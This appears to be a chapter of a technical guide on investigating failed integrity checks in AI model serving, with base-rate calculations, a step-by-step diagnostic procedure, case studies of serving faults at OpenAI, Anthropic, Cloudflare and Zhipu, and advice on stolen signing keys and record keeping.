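The California duty for platforms begins on 1 January 2027. It also covers digital signatures that follow widely adopted standards, and it applies as far as is technically feasible. If a platform keeps an image's C2PA manifest but re-encodes the image, the digest will no longer match and the manifest will lose its evidence of integrity. To preserve that evidence, the platform would have to keep the original file available or sign a new manifest that records the re-encoding.

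## Investigating a failed check

A failed check shows that a file, a response or a quality score differs from what the verifier expected. The cause may be an attack, a failing memory chip, a recent software update or a mistake in the check itself. A digest mismatch always means that some bytes differ, but a statistical test on outputs can fail by chance, so the operator has to know how many false alarms to expect.

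### How many alarms are real

Suppose a provider checks 100,000 responses a day, and someone has altered 10 of them. The test detects 90% of altered responses and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones:

- Real alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100

Only 9 of the 109 alarms, about 8%, are real, because honest responses outnumber altered ones by 10,000 to one.

Suppose the provider runs a second test, with the same error rates, on the 109 flagged responses. On average it confirms 8.1 of the 9 real alarms and 0.1 of the 100 false ones, so about 99% of the confirmed alarms are real. But the two tests together detect only 81% of altered responses, compared with 90% for the first test alone.

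The calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If half of the false alarms come from servers whose chat template differs from the reference copy's, a second test against the same reference copy will flag those 50 responses again, and only about 8 of the 58 confirmed alarms will be real. The second test should therefore use different evidence, such as a provider's signature or a digest of the server's memory.

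Grouping the alarms by server also helps. With 50 servers, 100 false alarms average two per server. If one faulty server produced all nine real alarms, it would have about 11 alarms in total. By chance alone, at least one of the 50 servers would have 11 or more only about once in six years.

### The order of investigation

The steps below are for an operator with access to the server.

1. Preserve the evidence. The operator takes the server out of service without restarting it, because a restart erases flipped bits and damaged cache entries. The operator then saves the request, the exact response, the tokens, the seed and any signatures. This rules nothing out, but every later step depends on it.
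2. Confirm the reference. The operator gets the expected digest again from an independent source and runs the check on a copy known to be good. If the good copy fails too, the check or its reference is wrong, and the alarm is no evidence against the server. Someone may have changed the reference on purpose, which needs its own investigation.
3. Hash the files again. A match rules out a lasting change to the stored files, but not one that someone has since reversed. If the digests differ, the manifest shows which file changed. If two readings of the same file give different digests and nobody has written to it, the hardware is probably failing.
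4. Compare the configuration and template. The operator compares the tokens that reached the model with those that the approved template and tokenizer produce from the same request. Identical tokens rule out a changed template, a changed tokenizer and hidden instructions. Sampling and quantization settings need a separate comparison, because they don't show up in the input tokens.
5. Replay the request on another machine, with verified files and the same tokens, seed and settings. If the second machine makes the same mistake, a hardware fault in the first is very unlikely, and the shared software or settings are the main suspects. If it doesn't, the cause may be the first machine or the load on it at the time.
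6. Bypass the relay. The client compares the digest of what it received with the provider's record of what it sent. A match rules out the relay. A good answer to a new, direct request is weaker evidence, because a fault or an attack may affect only some requests.

A client without access to the server can save the evidence, confirm the reference and bypass the relay, but needs the provider's help with the remaining steps. If a provider's signature on a response fails verification, the client should check the key and investigate the relay next, because the failure doesn't suggest that the weights were altered.

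OpenAI used several of these steps in October 2025 after complaints about its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes how engineers traced individual complaints to the hardware that had produced the responses. They ran the same evaluations on each type of hardware, found that the model did slightly worse on some older machines, and removed those machines. They also compared the raw tokens that API versions spanning several months sent to the model, and the only difference was two extra newline characters, which they judged harmless. A sampling bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

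OpenAI found no single large cause, but a search like this can miss faults. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user called johnzfitch, describes another fault in the Codex program that runs on users' computers. The fault shipped on October 1, 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings, and johnzfitch reported its cause in January 2026.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that serve Claude.

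| Fault | Models | Reported extent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests from August 5, and 16% in the worst hour on August 31 |
| Unlikely tokens got high probabilities | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2, no share published |
| The most probable token sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August, no share published |

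The routing fault affected few requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on August 29 sent more to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had many bad answers while others had none.

The second fault, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips.

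The third was a compiler bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results at certain batch sizes. An earlier workaround had been hiding it. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added the workaround. This happened because some steps ran in 16-bit precision and others in 32-bit, so they could produce different most probable tokens. In late August, engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug.

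Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small trial releases. The benchmarks missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the affected conversations. When complaints rose on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's load-balancing change.

Differences between models and platforms helped to separate the faults. Only the routing fault occurred on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and Haiku 3.5 had only the token-selection fault. The faults were hardest to separate on Sonnet 4, since all three may have affected it. Anthropic never reproduced the token-selection fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), did not add Opus 3 to the affected models until September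 12.

Digests, signatures and an attested Merkle root would have missed all three faults, because nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that any weights changed. The signatures on responses would also have verified, since Anthropic itself sent the bad answers. Checksums on matrix multiplication don't cover token selection, so they would have missed the third fault.

Replaying responses against a reference copy would have been the best test for the second and third faults, because the wrongly chosen tokens would have scored badly. The reference copy must run on different hardware or software, or it may repeat the mistake. Anthropic made a similar comparison when it found that the faulty code gave correct results on CPUs. A replay would reveal the routing fault only if the two kinds of server chose measurably different tokens.

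The sample also has to include affected requests. When 0.8% of requests are affected, a verifier needs about 370 random requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. On Amazon's service, where the share peaked at 0.18%, it needs about 1,660. The requests must come from many separate conversations, because one conversation tends to stay on one server. A client sending a single test request every hour would have encountered the early routing fault about once every five days.

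Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Testing in production matters most for the routing fault, because a test sent directly to a correctly configured server can't detect that users' requests are going to other servers.

### Incidents in 2026

From August 27 to September 9, Cloudflare's hosted version of the open model GLM-5.3 gave some customers text from other customers' requests. *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (Cloudflare, 2026) attributes this to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang. *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) counts 155 affected responses, all to prompts of more than 681,280 tokens.

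Cloudflare used one group of GPUs to read prompts and fill the cache, and another to write answers from it. The model accepted prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache on the first group held only 681,280. SGLang replaced each prompt too long for that cache with a one-token placeholder, instead of rejecting it with an error as Cloudflare expected, so the first group filled only one page of the cache. The second group then read every page reserved for the request, including pages that still held other people's data. Cloudflare's tests had checked status codes and speed but not the content of the answers.

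Random replays would rarely have included such long prompts, so a tester should also try requests at the limits of a service's settings. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes a check that gives each cache page a new tag whenever the server reassigns it, and stops a request that tries to read a page with the wrong tag. The check slows the server by less than 1%. Cloudflare doesn't say whether it was on for GLM-5.3, and it might have missed the fault anyway, because the pages did belong to the request and only their contents were old. SGLang's checksum on transferred cache data is better suited to this kind of fault, but it is off by default.

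Users of GLM-5, an earlier Zhipu AI model, reported garbled and repetitive answers that engineers couldn't reproduce on an ordinary test system. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of the company's own post, the fault appeared only when engineers imitated real traffic and raised the load, and then in only 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests. A clean replay on an idle machine therefore proves very little, and even under load an investigator needs roughly 6,000 to 10,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

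The main cause was that the server reused parts of the cache before an earlier request had finished writing to them. Zhipu also found warning signs in speculative decoding. The cache was often wrong when the large model accepted very few of the small model's drafted tokens, and the answer was often stuck in repetition when it accepted nearly all of them. The server now stops a response in either case. Checking the acceptance rate needs no reference copy, so it could serve as a second test.

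Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a decline in quality in March and April to three changes in Claude Code, not in the model. The first lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons. The second was meant to delete old reasoning once after an idle hour, but a bug deleted it at every later turn. The third added an instruction to write shorter answers, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%. The API was working normally, so tests of the weights or of direct API requests would have found nothing. Comparing the requests Claude Code sent before and after each change would have shown all three.

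### When someone steals a key

A stolen signing key casts doubt on checks that have already passed. The developer first has to estimate the earliest time the thief could have used the key, then revoke it by announcing that verifiers must stop accepting it. A verifier that doesn't check for these announcements will keep accepting models signed by the thief.

If a signing key is stolen, signatures made before the theft can remain valid, but only if someone other than the signer recorded when they were made. The thief can write any date into a signature but can't add a backdated entry to a sound public log such as Sigstore's. Without a log, a verifier can rely on a digest that it saved before the theft.

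The developer then signs its models again with a new key. It should sign offline copies that match digests recorded before the theft, because the thief may have replaced the copies on a hub. It also has to announce the new key through a channel that doesn't depend on the old one. Otherwise, the thief could use the old key to endorse a key of their own.

If an attacker takes over an account or training job that signs with Sigstore, the developer regains control of it, looks up every log entry made while the attacker had control, and tells verifiers which ones to reject. Otherwise, verifiers would keep accepting the attacker's signatures even after the short-lived certificates expire.

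| Earlier verification | Does it remain good after the theft? |
|---|---|
| Model signature logged before the theft | Yes |
| Model signature with no independent date | Only if the verifier saved the digest before the theft |
| Signed response | Only if an independent record, such as a published Merkle root, shows that it existed before the theft |
| Tag made with a shared key | Only for a verifier with its own record from before the theft |
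| Attestation report received before the theft | Yes for the client that requested it, but a third party can't confirm the date |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, if the client can still trust the source of the commitment |

AIRP's rule of rejecting everything signed with a possibly stolen key is stricter than the table's guidance, but safer for a client program that can't look up independent records.

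If a processor's attestation key is stolen, the manufacturer has to revoke its certificate, and clients have to download the updated revocation list. The operator can't revoke the key alone. Reports forged with a stolen key look genuine, so the manufacturer may not learn of the theft for a long time. Once the theft is known, clients should treat every report from that processor as suspect unless they can establish when the theft happened. Revocation can't recover prompts or private weights already sent to a fake server.

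### What to record beforehand

Most of these steps fail if nobody kept the right records. An operator needs:

- **For each release:** the signed manifest, an offline copy of the verified files, and a digest of the weights as the server loads them into memory.
- **For each change to the service:** the time and the old and new settings, including templates, software versions and routing rules.
- **For each response:** an identifier, the time, the server, the sampling settings, the seed, the batch size at each step, and digests of the input and output.
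- **For each check:** the result and the reference it used. Passes matter too, because the last one helps to date the start of a fault.
- **For each signing key:** every authorized use, so that the developer can pick out a thief's signatures.

Clients can keep their own records. Cloudflare's *glm-5.3-flash* documentation lists an identifier, creation time, model name and system fingerprint among the response fields, though the fingerprint may be empty. A client can also request log probabilities and send a seed, but Cloudflare promises only a best effort to make sampling repeatable.

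Storage is cheap, since records for 100,000 responses a day take up only 50 MB at 500 bytes each. Privacy is the larger problem, because a replay needs the full prompt. If the provider stores only a digest, it can check a text that someone else supplies but can't recover the text itself. As a compromise, the provider can store digests made with private random numbers, while clients keep the texts and hand over only the suspicious ones. This fails if the client hasn't kept the text. The provider can also send its own test prompts through the normal service and keep those in full, since they contain no personal data.

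Deleting records early protects users but can destroy evidence. Anthropic's routing fault began on August 5. Anthropic released the fix on September 4, and it reached the last platform on September 18. If records were deleted after 30 days, those of the first affected requests would have disappeared around the day the fix was released. An operator could keep digests and settings for a year and full texts for a few weeks, and suspend deletion when an investigation starts. The saved texts also need strict access controls, since they may contain other people's data, as Cloudflare's 155 responses did.
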